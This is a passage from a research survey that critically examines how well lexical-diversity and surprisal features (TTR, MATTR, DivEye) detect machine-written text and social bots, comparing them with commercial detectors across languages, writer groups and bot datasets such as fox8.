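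The count of unique words has a more serious problem. It depends on which other texts are in the collection, so it can't be computed from one text alone. El Attar and colleagues also tested their classifier on four new kinds of text by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol. Both models continued the same human openings, so a rare word that both used no longer counted as unique, while each human text had only one version. The three lexical richness features alone scored 89.4% in this test, compared with 81.1% for all 284 features. Some of that success could come from how the collection was built.

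The importance of lexical richness also depended on the model. When the classifier was trained and tested on a single family of models, removing lexical richness lowered the score by 9.5 points for Google's older FLAN-T5 models, made no real difference for OpenAI's, and slightly improved the result for GLM, a Chinese family. Lexical richness did help with the OpenAI and GLM families when the classifier had been trained only on other families.

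Results for unseen families also show why the threshold matters. The average AUC was 0.96, but the average macro F1 was only 62%. The scores of the new texts had shifted relative to the threshold, and human texts heavily outnumbered machine texts, so even a modest false positive rate substantially lowers macro F1.

### DivEye: variety in surprisal

A text's surprisal can vary from word to word even if its vocabulary is ordinary. *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (Basani and Chen, 2025) presents DivEye, a detector built on the idea that surprisal fluctuates more in human text than in machine text. In a first check with 200 human essays and 200 by GPT-4 Turbo, the mean and variance of surprisal tended to be lower in the machine essays.

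DivEye first uses GPT-2 to compute the surprisal $S_t$ of each token (a word or part of a word). It then summarizes the sequence in nine numbers, calculated from the surprisals, the change from one token to the next, $\Delta_t=S_t-S_{t-1}$, and the change in that change, $\Delta^2_t=\Delta_t-\Delta_{t-1}$. Finally, a classifier trained on labelled texts turns the nine numbers into a probability. The table shows the second step for five tokens with surprisals of 1, 2, 7, 2 and 3. The first differences are 1, 5, −5 and 1, and the second differences are 4, −10 and 6.

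| Feature | How to compute it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean surprisal, $\mu$ | Sum of $S_t$ divided by $n$ | 3 |
| Variance, $\sigma^2$ | Sum of $(S_t-\mu)^2$ divided by $n-1$ | 5.5 |
| Skewness | Mean of $((S_t-\mu)/\sigma)^3$ | 0.84 |
| Kurtosis | Mean of $((S_t-\mu)/\sigma)^4$, minus 3 | −1.19 |
| Mean of first differences | Sum of $\Delta_t$ divided by $n-1$ | 0.5 |
| Variance of first differences | Squared deviations from their mean, divided by $n-2$ | 17 |
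| Variance of second differences | Squared deviations from their mean, divided by $n-3$ | 76 |
| Entropy of second differences | Sort the values into 20 bins and take the entropy of the shares | 1.10 |
| Autocorrelation of second differences | Mean product of neighbouring deviations, divided by the variance | −0.66 |

Skewness is high when a few tokens are much more surprising than the rest, and kurtosis is high when extreme values are common. The last five features are meant to capture rhythm. If each surprisal were independent of the others, the first differences would have twice the variance of the surprisals, the second differences would have six times the variance, and the autocorrelation would be −2/3. Only departures from these values reflect the order of the words.

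One of the five, the mean of the first differences, doesn't measure fluctuation. The differences add up to the last surprisal minus the first, so their mean depends only on how the text begins and ends. It could pick up something as trivial as whether the text stops mid-sentence.

The classifier is XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. Basani and Chen use 200, each up to 12 levels deep. Trees can classify a text as machine-written when a value is either unusually low or unusually high, which a weighted sum cannot do. This may be why DivEye recognized 96% of 50 texts that Llama-3.1-8B wrote at a temperature of 1.6, and almost all of 500 sequences of random tokens, although such text should be more surprising than human writing.

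Adding the five difference features to the other four raised the AUC from 0.82 to 0.88 on the most varied part of MAGE, which covers many kinds of text and many models. Basani and Chen then removed each feature in turn. Removing the entropy of the second differences lowered the AUC most (by 0.026), followed by skewness (by 0.024). Removing the mean surprisal lowered it by only 0.001, so ordinary perplexity added almost nothing beyond the other features.

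#### Results alone and in combination

On this part of MAGE, DivEye's AUC of 0.88 was well above that of Binoculars (0.71), which compares the predictions of two language models, and Fast-DetectGPT (0.70), which compares a text's probability with that of alternatives. DivEye's features need no training, but its classifier learns from labelled examples, so the method is not entirely zero-shot, as Basani and Chen call it. This training gives it an advantage over detectors that have none, and it is fairer to compare it with detectors that also learn from labelled examples. BiScope, which also trains a small classifier on statistics from a language model, scored 0.86. Longformer, a neural network trained on the texts directly, scored 0.99.

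DivEye did much better on the RAID collection, where it nearly matched the best neural detector in the comparison. It had an AUC of 0.984 and caught 93.6% of machine texts at a false positive rate of 5%, against 0.986 and 93.9% for the neural detector. How DivEye ranks against neural detectors therefore depends on the collection. Its performance also fell less than Longformer's when another model had paraphrased the machine text, with an AUC of 0.87 against 0.75.

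Basani and Chen report that adding DivEye's features to existing detectors improves them by up to 18.7 points. That figure is for RADAR, a neural detector whose accuracy on MAGE rose from 61.3% to 80.0%. DivEye alone already had 78.2%, so RADAR contributed less than two points. Combining DivEye with Binoculars gave 76.6%, which was worse than DivEye alone. The best evidence that different signals complement each other is the result for BiScope, whose accuracy rose from 75.1% alone to 84.5% with DivEye, more than six points above either detector by itself.

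In *DivEye at PAN 2025*, Basani and Chen (2025) describe their entry to PAN, a series of competitions in authorship analysis. On the organizers' validation texts, DivEye had an AUC of 0.961 alone and 0.997 when combined with BiScope. One of the official baselines, a linear classifier that weights the words of a text, scored 0.996. When the training and test texts are similar, a model's word choice can be a better sign of AI-generated text than fluctuations in surprisal.

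DivEye performs poorly on short texts. When Basani and Chen cut the MAGE texts to ten tokens, its AUC was 0.62, and it rose steadily with length to 0.88 at 256 tokens. A typical social media post would fall near the lower end of this range, where DivEye's nine statistics are mostly noise because they are computed from only a dozen or so numbers.

### Comparison with trained neural detectors

Neural detectors learn their own features from many labelled texts. According to *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), the commercial detector Pangram is a Transformer, the type of network used in language models, and its developers repeatedly retrain it on hard examples. GPTZero, another commercial detector, classifies a document sentence by sentence.

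Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested both of these detectors alongside OriginalityAI, another commercial detector, and RoBERTa, an open neural model. Their corpus of 1,992 passages covered news, blogs, novels, résumés and two kinds of reviews. They matched the human texts with texts by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On medium and long passages, Pangram almost never mistook human text for AI text or the reverse. The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals* adds that the other two commercial detectors wrongly flagged at most 1% of longer human texts but struggled with very short ones. Pangram still performed well on passages of fewer than 50 words.

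RoBERTa did far worse. BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a brief on the same study, reports that open-source detection misclassified up to 78% of human text. RoBERTa is also a neural network, so using a neural network can't by itself explain the commercial detectors' success. Their training data and continued updates probably matter a lot.

Jabarian and Imas also compared the detectors at fixed limits on the false positive rate. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without missing much more machine text. Their study included no detector based on diversity statistics, but GEN includes a similar comparison. At a false positive rate of 1%, the 14 features caught 80% of fully generated texts and EditLens caught 99%.

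Other tests also found that commercial detectors have low error rates on ordinary text. *Synthetic Sources* (2026) found that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified 200 human texts from RAID and every text the researchers generated with newer models. Epoch AI, a research institute, tested Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI at their default settings. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that, on 495 human passages written before ChatGPT, Pangram and GPTZero raised no false alarms and OriginalityAI raised 19. The detectors missed at most 0.7% of machine texts written from simple prompts, but they missed more when a model imitated a particular author.

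A detector that raises no false alarms in 495 passages could still wrongly flag up to about 0.7% of human posts, or 700 per 100,000. The false positive rate also depends on how a platform treats uncertain verdicts. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for Pangram and GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT, but higher rates if "mixed" verdicts counted as AI use, especially for Pangram.

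Detectors built on variety are usually less accurate than good neural ones on text like their training data, but the difference can shrink or reverse on unfamiliar text. On the new texts by GPT-4 and GPT-5.6-sol, El Attar and colleagues' features had almost the same AUC as Longformer (0.88 against 0.89). Their macro F1 was higher (81% against 70%) because Longformer's threshold fitted these texts less well.

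The main advantage of simple features is that people can inspect them. In logistic regression, multiplying a feature's value by its weight gives the amount it raised or lowered the score. A user whose post is flagged could recount the words and check the type-token ratio. Researchers can also notice when a feature depends on text length or on the make-up of a collection, which is much harder to detect in a neural network.

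An explanation of the score is not evidence of who wrote the text. "Your post repeats few words" may be true of a careful human writer, who cannot refute the verdict by checking the count. The weights also need careful interpretation, because the type-token ratio, entropy, burstiness and length all come from the same word counts, and the importance of one depends on which others the classifier includes. DivEye is even harder to explain to a user. Each of its nine numbers has a definition, but the verdict depends on 200 decision trees and on GPT-2's predictions.

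## Tests with new models, languages and writers

A detector is trained on text from particular models, subjects and writers, but a platform would run it on text from others. Researchers can estimate how much worse it would perform by changing one of these conditions at a time between training and testing. Such tests matter especially for diversity statistics, because a change of model can reverse the difference between human and machine text. In the essays studied by Herbold and colleagues, a rule that treats low MTLD as a sign of a machine would work for GPT-3.5 but have an AUC of about 0.34 for GPT-4, which is worse than guessing.

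### New models, subjects and prompts

In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) tried to find out which linguistic features are associated with a loss of detector accuracy. They collected 12,000 human texts, split equally among scientific abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions. Seven open models each wrote a counterpart to every text using each of six kinds of prompt, producing 504,000 machine texts. They trained a separate neural detector for each combination of model, text type and prompt, then tested it on texts that differed from its training texts in only one of the three.

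Most detectors were nearly perfect on text like their training data. Accuracy fell most when the subject was new. Average accuracy was as low as 57% when detectors trained on abstracts classified news, though detectors trained on reviews or answers did better. A new prompt mattered mainly when the model was given three human examples before writing, which lowered accuracy to 80–89%. Detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar also did poorly on text by Llama.

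For each of 80 features, Xia and colleagues then took the gap between human and machine text in the training data and subtracted the gap in the test data:

$$\Delta_f=(f_{\text{human}}-f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{train}}-(f_{\text{human}}-f_{\text{AI}})_{\text{test}}$$

They correlated this shift with accuracy and took the absolute value of the result. The table gives the correlations for detectors based on the neural networks DeBERTa (first) and RoBERTa (second).

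| Feature | New prompt | New model | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATTR | 0.04 / 0.03 | 0.31 / 0.33 | 0.10 / 0.10 |
| Past tense | 0.02 / 0.01 | 0.42 / 0.32 | 0.03 / 0.05 |
| The pronoun "it" | 0.03 / 0.08 | 0.24 / 0.39 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| Passive voice | 0.11 / 0.05 | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.30 / 0.29 |

A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in accuracy, so shifts in lexical diversity are associated with some of the loss on new models but almost none of the loss on new prompts or subjects. Accuracy fell most on new subjects, but no feature remained significant there after Xia and colleagues corrected for the number of features they tested.

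Swapping the training and test sources reverses the sign of the shift, which limits what these correlations can show. Suppose people use more varied words than one model and less varied words than another, and a detector trained on either model is only 60% accurate on the other. The shift is positive in one direction and negative in the other, but the accuracy is the same, so the correlation is zero even though the difference in variety could be the whole reason for the failure. If Xia and colleagues applied the formula as printed, their correlations only reflect cases where a detector transfers better in one direction than in the other. The low values for MATTR therefore don't rule it out as a cause.

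### Other languages

The type-token ratio (TTR) depends on the language as well as the writer's vocabulary. The English words "good boy, good boys, good girl" contain six tokens and four types, a TTR of 0.67. The Hindi equivalent, "acchā laṛkā, acche laṛke, acchī laṛkī", contains six types and has a TTR of 1, because the adjective's ending changes with the gender and number of the noun. Reducing each word to its dictionary form gives 0.5 in both languages. A threshold set on English text is therefore unreliable for Hindi. Even within Hindi, a text about men and women can score higher than one about men alone, unless the program removes the endings first.

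Agrahari, Kumar and Singh (2026) built a benchmark of about a million Hindi texts, described in *TRIDENT AND SHAKTI*. People wrote 83,900 of them, eight models wrote 503,400, and the rest are altered versions of the machine texts. The average type-token ratio was 0.84 for the human texts and between 0.40 and 0.60 for the models' texts, which Agrahari and colleagues interpret as more repetition by the models.

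Length could explain most or all of this gap. Human texts averaged 29 words, while the models' averages ranged from 115 to 773. GPT-3.5 had the highest TTR of the models, 0.60, with an average of 127 words. Under Heaps' law with an exponent of 0.6, a human text of that length would have a TTR of about 0.47, making GPT-3.5's text more varied. With an exponent of 0.8, the human TTR would be 0.63, slightly above GPT-3.5's. The higher exponent may suit such short texts better, since few words have had a chance to recur. The published averages can't settle whether the human texts were more varied, but measuring MATTR, or TTR on texts cut to equal length, could.

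Software made for English can cause further errors. In the benchmark's figures, 139 of the 171 characters in the average human text are classed as "special characters", which suggests that the program treated ordinary Hindi letters as symbols. Agrahari and colleagues warn against relying on single lexical features. Their detector uses a language model to translate a text into another language and back, and flags the text if it changes little.

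### Short posts and adapted models

Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, tested detectors on posts like those on X. They took 11,000 human posts from before March 2022 on 11 contested topics, including abortion, Brexit and COVID-19, and generated 505,159 posts on the same topics. Some of the generated posts came from ordinary chat models and others from versions of those models trained further on social media posts, which is a common practice.

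The table gives average length in characters, average TTR, and accuracy on equal numbers of human and machine posts. The first accuracy column is for a neural detector trained on posts by the same model, and the second is for the commercial detector GPTZero, used without modification.

| Writer | Length | TTR | Accuracy, trained detector | Accuracy, GPTZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 140 | 0.90 | – | – |
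| GPT-4o | 210 | 0.90 | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 230 | 0.89 | 99.7% | 97.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 270 | 0.83 | 99.2% | 91.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 270 | 0.81 | 99.0% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o, adapted | 150 | 0.89 | 71.6% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, adapted | 150 | 0.88 | 74.1% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, adapted | 140 | 0.88 | 80.3% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, adapted | 160 | 0.87 | 83.8% | 49.8% |

The trained detector had learned from labelled posts by the model it was tested on, which a platform would rarely have for the model behind a campaign. Even so, it caught as few as 13% of the posts by an adapted model when it could wrongly flag only 1% of human posts. None of the detectors that Dawkins and colleagues used without further training caught more than 5% at that rate.

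People did little better than chance at telling human posts from machine posts. Dawkins and colleagues recruited 250 participants online and showed each of them 30 posts, half written by humans. Average accuracy was 61% when the machine posts came from ordinary GPT-4o and 54% when they came from the adapted version.

Dawkins and colleagues conclude from the TTRs that the ordinary models tend to be less lexically diverse than people. But the models with the lowest ratios also wrote the longest posts, nearly twice as long as the human ones. The Llama posts had roughly 50 words, assuming about five characters per word, including the space. In the English exam essays studied by Kendro and colleagues, people used about 38.5 different dictionary forms per 50 words, a ratio of 0.77, so Llama's 0.83 isn't low for that length. GPT-4o matched the human TTR in posts that were 50% longer, which if anything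 suggests greater variety.

Vocabulary also contributed little to the high accuracy on ordinary GPT-4o. The effect sizes that Dawkins and colleagues report for this model convert to AUCs of 0.54 for low TTR and 0.96 for frequent emojis as signs of machine writing. For the adapted version, the AUC for emojis was 0.52. A detector can therefore be almost perfect on short posts because of a feature that is unrelated to variety and disappears when the model changes.

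Scoring whole accounts might recover some accuracy, but only if the scores of single posts give some indication of whether a human or an AI wrote them. On text from the adapted GPT-4o, the best version of Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 0.534. Under the normal model used earlier for pooled posts, averaging the scores of 100 independent posts would raise the AUC to about 0.80. If scores from the same account had a correlation of 0.1, the AUC would reach only 0.60.

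### Imitation of one author

Instructions alone seem to change a model's vocabulary less than further training does. In *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, Zeng and Nini (2026) asked GPT-4o to rewrite texts in the style of particular people. They used emails by 76 Enron employees, text messages by 46 people and tweets by 60, and tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure with several rounds of planning. Six authorship verification programs, which estimate whether a given person wrote a text, rejected most of the imitations, and no prompt was consistently better than the others.

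Some programs rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected genuine texts by other people. For emails, the correct rejection rate of a neural program called LUAR was 69% higher for imitations than for human texts. To find out why, Zeng and Nini cut all texts to the same length and compared their TTR, word entropy and compressed size. In all three genres, the imitations scored higher than the imitated authors' texts on every measure, so they were more varied and less repetitive. People reuse favourite phrases, and one of the programs, n-gram tracing, looks for short strings of characters that recur in an author's texts. An imitation with too few repetitions fails that test even if it copies the author's punctuation and slang.

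Because the texts were of equal length, this is stronger evidence of high variety than the raw ratios for social media posts. However, Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o imitate every author in a genre by rewriting the same source text. If that text had an unusually rich vocabulary, every imitation could have inherited it. The same result in three genres makes this less likely, but three source texts are few, and the source texts' own scores would have been a useful check.

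The result also may not hold for a bot's account. Zeng and Nini joined tweets into texts of about 500 words, and GPT-4o rewrote each text as a whole. A bot writes its posts one at a time, so its repetition may show only across posts, as in the replies that Nudo and colleagues pooled. Zeng and Nini also did not test models with further training. In the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues, such training brought posts much closer to human ones in length, emojis and other features.

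### The dispute over non-native writers

In 2023 the main worry was that detectors would mistake people with a small vocabulary for machines. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for the TOEFL and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the American ones as AI-generated.

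All seven detectors flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays, about 20% of the total. If each had flagged 61% of the essays independently, all seven would have flagged the same essay only about 3% of the time, so the 18 essays probably had something in common that triggered the detectors. Liang and colleagues proposed that non-native writers use a narrower range of words, which makes their text predictable, and that detectors classify predictable text as machine-written. The 18 essays did have lower perplexity than the rest.

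Liang and colleagues also used ChatGPT to change the vocabulary of the essays. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after it enriched their word choices, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs. The enriched essays were partly machine-written but were flagged less often, which is good evidence that these detectors responded to word choice rather than authorship. It is weaker evidence that they responded to variety, because changing the wording also changes how predictable a text is. The TOEFL and American writers also differed in age, education and essay topic, not only in native language.

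The claim has become less precise as others have repeated it. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), a doctoral thesis that reprints the experiment, reports that 97.8% of the TOEFL essays were flagged by at least one of the seven detectors. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, attributes nearly the same figure to a single detector. It also presents the bias as a property of widely used detectors, although the experiment dates from the first months after ChatGPT's release.

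#### Czech essays and a newer detector

In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) repeated the comparison in Czech and ran a newer commercial detector, Plagramme, on the original English essays. They used a small Llama model to measure average surprisal, which they call entropy.

| Writers | Average surprisal | Flagged by Plagramme |
|---|---|---|
| Czech, non-native | 3.48 | 2% |
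| Czech, native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 1% |
| Czech, advanced non-native | 2.97 | 0% |
| Czech, native, aged 16 to 18 | 2.85 | 3.5% |
| English, Chinese students (TOEFL) | 2.50 | 23.1% |
| English, American eighth-graders | 2.99 | 0% |

In Czech, the non-native essays were less predictable than the native ones, though the difference between the two advanced groups, with 29 essays each, was not significant. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the lower predictability to mistakes, because a language model gives a misspelled word or a wrong ending a low probability. A small vocabulary makes text easier to predict, but Czech words have many endings to get wrong, so in their account the effect of the mistakes is larger.

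Plagramme and two detectors that Al Ali and colleagues trained showed no consistent bias against non-native writers of Czech. The evidence for Plagramme is limited because each group had at most 100 essays, so the difference between 2% and 1% is one essay.

The English result is less encouraging. The detector flagged 21 of 91 TOEFL essays (23%) and none of the 88 American ones. Al Ali and colleagues stress that the TOEFL figure is down from 61%, but the gap between the two groups is still large. The detector's scores were almost unrelated to surprisal, so predictability no longer explains the gap. Something else about the essays must explain it, and that may not be the writers' native language.

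#### The same manuscript before and after editing

Comparing two groups of writers always brings in other differences between them. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this by comparing each document with a corrected version of itself. An English editing service supplied 135,389 documents by non-native writers, mostly academic papers and application essays, along with the corrections by native-speaking editors. One of the three researchers works for the company that supplied the documents. The table shows the false positive rates of five of the 13 detectors they ran, on documents from before ChatGPT.

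| Detector | Original | After editing |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank, based on how likely each word is | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RoBERTa | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a neural classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

These false positive rates can't be used to rank the detectors. Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, so a rate of 100% may only mean that 0.5 was a bad threshold for that detector. They also tested no machine texts, and a program that never flags anything would have a false positive rate of zero. DivEye, which measures variety in surprisal, flagged only 0.4% of the originals, but we don't know how many machine texts it would have caught at that threshold.

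The same editing corrections made Fast-DetectGPT flag more documents and MAGE fewer, though a person had written both the original and edited versions. So detectors don't all share a single bias, and a writer who pays for editing may be less likely to be flagged by one detector but more likely to be flagged by another.

Variety explains very little of this. In a sample of 6,000 documents, editing raised the average TTR from 0.407 to 0.412, while the median length changed by less than seven words. Detector scores tended to fall where TTR rose more, as the 2023 explanation predicts, but the correlations were only between −0.06 and −0.07, which accounts for about half a percent of the variation in score changes. However, the edits changed TTR too little for the experiment to reveal much about larger differences in vocabulary.

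### If high variety counts as evidence

The 2023 explanation was based on the assumption that low variety makes a text look machine-written. Single essays by recent models tend to have high variety, so a detector that has learned this would be more likely to wrongly flag people whose writing is highly varied. In the essays of Kendro and colleagues, the human scores had a standard deviation of around 1.8 types per 50 words. If those scores are normally distributed, flagging every essay above 42.7 would flag 1% of the human writers. It would also catch nearly all of the GPT-4.5 essays, but few of those by GPT-4.

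If one group of people averaged 1.8 types more than the rest, with the same spread, the threshold would flag 9% of them. It would flag only about 0.04% of a group that averaged 1.8 types less. A modest difference in vocabulary can therefore produce a large difference in the rate of false accusations, even if the overall rate looks acceptable.

People with a large vocabulary, and those who avoid repeating words, would face most of the risk. Non-native writers would be safer if they used fewer different words, although native and non-native writers scored almost the same in those essays. Learners who spell one word in several ways could still score high unless the program corrects spelling first. Non-native writers who have a model improve their English could lose most from the change, because the richer wording that protected them from the detectors of 2023 would count against them here.

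A detector that judges whole accounts could mistake people whose writing is less varied for bots, because large collections of machine text tend to have low variety. Someone who is still learning a language, or who posts about a single subject, may use few different words over hundreds of posts. A platform that looked for high variety in single posts and low variety in whole accounts could wrongly flag fluent writers by the first rule and learners by the second.

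## Tests on labelled bot accounts

A bot detector has to judge who runs an account, which may not be who wrote its posts. A social bot may post only human writing, by reposting headlines or copying other users, and a person may post text from a chatbot. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an AI language model", a phrase from ChatGPT's refusals. They examined 100 of the accounts that had posted it and judged 76 of them to be people sharing the chatbot's output. A perfect detector of machine text would have flagged those posts, but classifying the accounts as bots would have been a mistake.

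Unlike a single text, an account has many posts, whose pooled scores are more reliable than one score, as well as a profile, a posting schedule and a network of followers. To find out how much each kind of evidence helps, researchers use collections of accounts already labelled as bots or people.

### Word statistics before ChatGPT

In *Lexical Analysis of Automated Accounts on Twitter*, Inuwa-Dutse, Bello and Korkontzelos (2018) tried to detect bots from four features of tweets: the type-token ratio, contractions, emoticons and a measure they call lexical diversity. They used two existing collections of labelled accounts and one of their own. Their best classifier was a random forest, which combines many decision trees.

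| Accounts | Features | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| First older collection, 1,326 accounts | Text | 0.65 |
| Second older collection, 1,131 accounts | Text | 0.66 |
| Second older collection | Account (age, followers, activity) | 0.71 |
| Second older collection | Both | 0.95 |
| New collection, 200 accounts | Text | 0.87 |

Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues define "lexical diversity" as the number of tokens left after removing links, mentions of other users and common words, divided by the number of all tokens. For example, "Read the full story" followed by a link has five tokens. "Read", "full" and "story" remain, so the score is 0.6. A tweet that repeated the word "win" ten times would score 1, because the measure is close to lexical density and doesn't capture variety. They also calculated the type-token ratio, which does capture variety, but they did so within single tweets, where few words have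 a chance to recur.

The text features may have worked best on the new collection because of how the researchers labelled it. They hand-checked accounts that Botometer, a bot-detection tool, had marked as likely bots, and one sign they looked for was links or hashtags making up more than 70% of an account's tweets. An account full of links scores low on their "lexical diversity" by definition, so part of the result comes from the labelling.

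People did score higher than bots on this measure in the new collection. But bots scored higher among accounts with many followers in the second older collection. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues attribute this to professionally managed accounts, such as the BBC's. Bots used more emoticons than people in every collection, although the researchers had expected the opposite. They call emoticons the most distinctive feature, and emoticons ranked second among the 18 text and account features they compared.

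The jump from 0.71 to 0.95 is suspiciously large. Under the normal model used earlier for pooled posts, combining two independent signals with AUCs of 0.71 and 0.66 would give about 0.76. Features can also interact, which the model ignores, but other work on the same collection didn't reach such high figures. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, classified 77% of the accounts correctly by asking at most three yes/no questions about each, and the best published accuracy they found was about 86%. Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues report an accuracy of 71% without their text features and 95% with them. The first figure seems low and the second high, although the samples differ because Inuwa-Dutse and colleagues left out accounts that didn't tweet in English.

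### The fox8 network

Yang and Menczer also found a network of bots that apparently used ChatGPT. Some of the bot-like accounts in their sample kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. Yang and Menczer collected all 1,140 accounts that linked to any of the three and named the network fox8, after one of the sites. The bots followed, retweeted and replied to one another, mostly promoted cryptocurrency, and posted selfies stolen from other websites. Their recent tweets included 1,205 that revealed the use of a language model, and 81% of these were refusals to write something harmful.

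To test detectors, Yang and Menczer added 1,140 human accounts from four older collections, whose posts predated ChatGPT. Botometer, which scores accounts on more than 1,000 features, caught almost none of the bots when the threshold was the midpoint of its scale. GPTZero gave probabilities of AI authorship near zero, even for tweets whose wording revealed that a language model had written them. A detector from OpenAI also gave most of the bots scores near zero when Yang and Menczer joined each account's tweets into one text, but it did better when they scored each tweet separately and averaged the results. The mean score was then 57.7 for bots and 48.6 for people, and the best threshold, 52.7, gave an F1 of 0.84 for the bots.

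The detector has a high false positive rate despite this F1. The account averages had a standard deviation of 2.6 for bots and 9.7 for people. If they were normally distributed, the threshold would catch 97% of the bots and flag 34% of the people, for an F1 of 0.84. On a platform where one account in a hundred is such a bot, about 97% of the flags would be wrong. Yang and Menczer had the same problem when they tried the detector on 1,986 random accounts. It flagged 815 (41%), but only a few of the 250 highest-scoring accounts looked suspicious. Many of the false alarms came from accounts with only one or two very short tweets. For example, "thank you" and "amen" both scored above 60.

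Yang and Menczer found fox8 because its operator failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals, which a simple keyword search would have removed. The network may therefore resemble only those run by careless operators. Every bot in it had linked to one of three websites, so a classifier could recognise these accounts by their links or their focus on cryptocurrency, without measuring how they write.

### Finding the post where a machine takes over

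In *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023) consider an attacker who hijacks a credible account and fills it with generated tweets. Their method calculates style features for every tweet, including punctuation counts, sentence length, readability and MATTR, then searches each feature's values along the timeline for an abrupt change. If at least 15% of the features show one, the method reports a change of author at the position where most of those features change.

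The test used 250 artificial timelines of 25 tweets, each with human tweets followed by machine ones. The method identified the first machine tweet exactly in 82% of the timelines and came within two tweets of it in 89%, whereas a random guess would be exactly right about 4% of the time. The machine tweets came from GPT-2 and another small model of that period, both trained further on human tweets about the same topics.

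Kumarage and colleagues also classified timelines written entirely by people or entirely by a model. The table shows the accuracy for different numbers of tweets.

| Detector | 1 tweet | 5 tweets | 20 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style features | 77% | 89% | 96% |
| Neural detector trained on tweets | 81% | 92% | 98% |
| Both | 88% | 94% | 99% |

Adding style features to the neural detector helped most with single tweets. Diversity probably accounts for little of this gain, because punctuation and phrasing features mattered more than MATTR and readability in both tasks. Kumarage and colleagues plausibly suggest that MATTR and readability need texts longer than tweets.

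### Replies in a user's style

Newer models can imitate a particular user from a few examples. In *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026) gave the open model Qwen3 8B three posts about politics and an X user's replies to them, then asked for that user's reply to a fourth post. They used both the original model and a version they had trained further on 5,000 such examples, which took about 100 minutes on one graphics card. A classifier then labelled each reply as written by a person, the original model or the further-trained model.

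| F1 for replies by | English | German |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Adapted model | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| People | 0.65 | 0.67 |

The table shows the results of the best classifier, which combined word frequencies, embeddings and a large set of features that included type-token ratios. Word frequencies alone gave 0.78 and 0.83 for the original model's replies, so the embeddings and other features added almost nothing there. The combination improved the scores for people and the adapted model, but the published results don't show whether type-token ratios contributed to that.

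The classifier often confused people's replies with the adapted model's. The detectors in the experiment by Dawkins and colleagues had the same problem with models trained on real posts. Münker and colleagues tested only one small model, and they scored each reply separately, so their results don't show how well a classifier could detect the model from all of an account's replies.

### Variety in what an account does

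Diversity statistics can describe an account's actions as well as its words. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly 3,389 bots spread their posts over the hours of the day. An account scores 1 if it posts equally in every hour and 0 if it posts once a day at a fixed time. A person who posts equally often in 16 hours and sleeps for the other eight would score about 0.87. Either extreme can be a sign of automation, so a rule that flags only low variety would miss bots that post around the clock.

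Sun and colleagues combined this score with 21 other features and Herdan's C for each bot's vocabulary, and sorted the bots into 18 types, from moderation tools to conversational bots built on GPT-2. Their data contain no human accounts, so the study couldn't test how well the features separate bots from people. But a single vocabulary threshold is unlikely to suit such varied bots.

*TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures variety in the order of an account's actions. It lists the actions in order of time as a string of letters, with O for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and compresses the string with zlib, which works the same way as gzip. An account that keeps cycling through a post, a retweet and a reply produces a repeating string, ORPORPORP and so on, which compresses to a very small size. The same actions in random order take up more space when compressed,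 although their entropy is the same. TRACE-Bot uses both the compressed size and its ratio to the original size.

The bots in fox8 may not fit the idea that bots follow more regular patterns than people. On average, 26% of their activity was original posts, 36% was replies and 38% was retweets or quotes. An account with that mix has an effective number of actions (the Hill number of order 1) of 2.96 out of a possible 3. A person who retweets 90% of the time and divides the rest equally would score 1.48. Yang and Menczer's speculation about a single probabilistic model implies that the bots chose their actions at random from the average mix. If so, their sequences would be harder to compress than those of many people. However, the mix varied much less among the bots than among people. Essays by recent models show the same contrast between individual diversity and similarity as a group.

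The number of tweets per account could also affect the result. The fox8 test data contain an average of 131 tweets per bot and 191 per person, and a shorter sequence compresses to a smaller size whatever its pattern.

### What text adds to other signals

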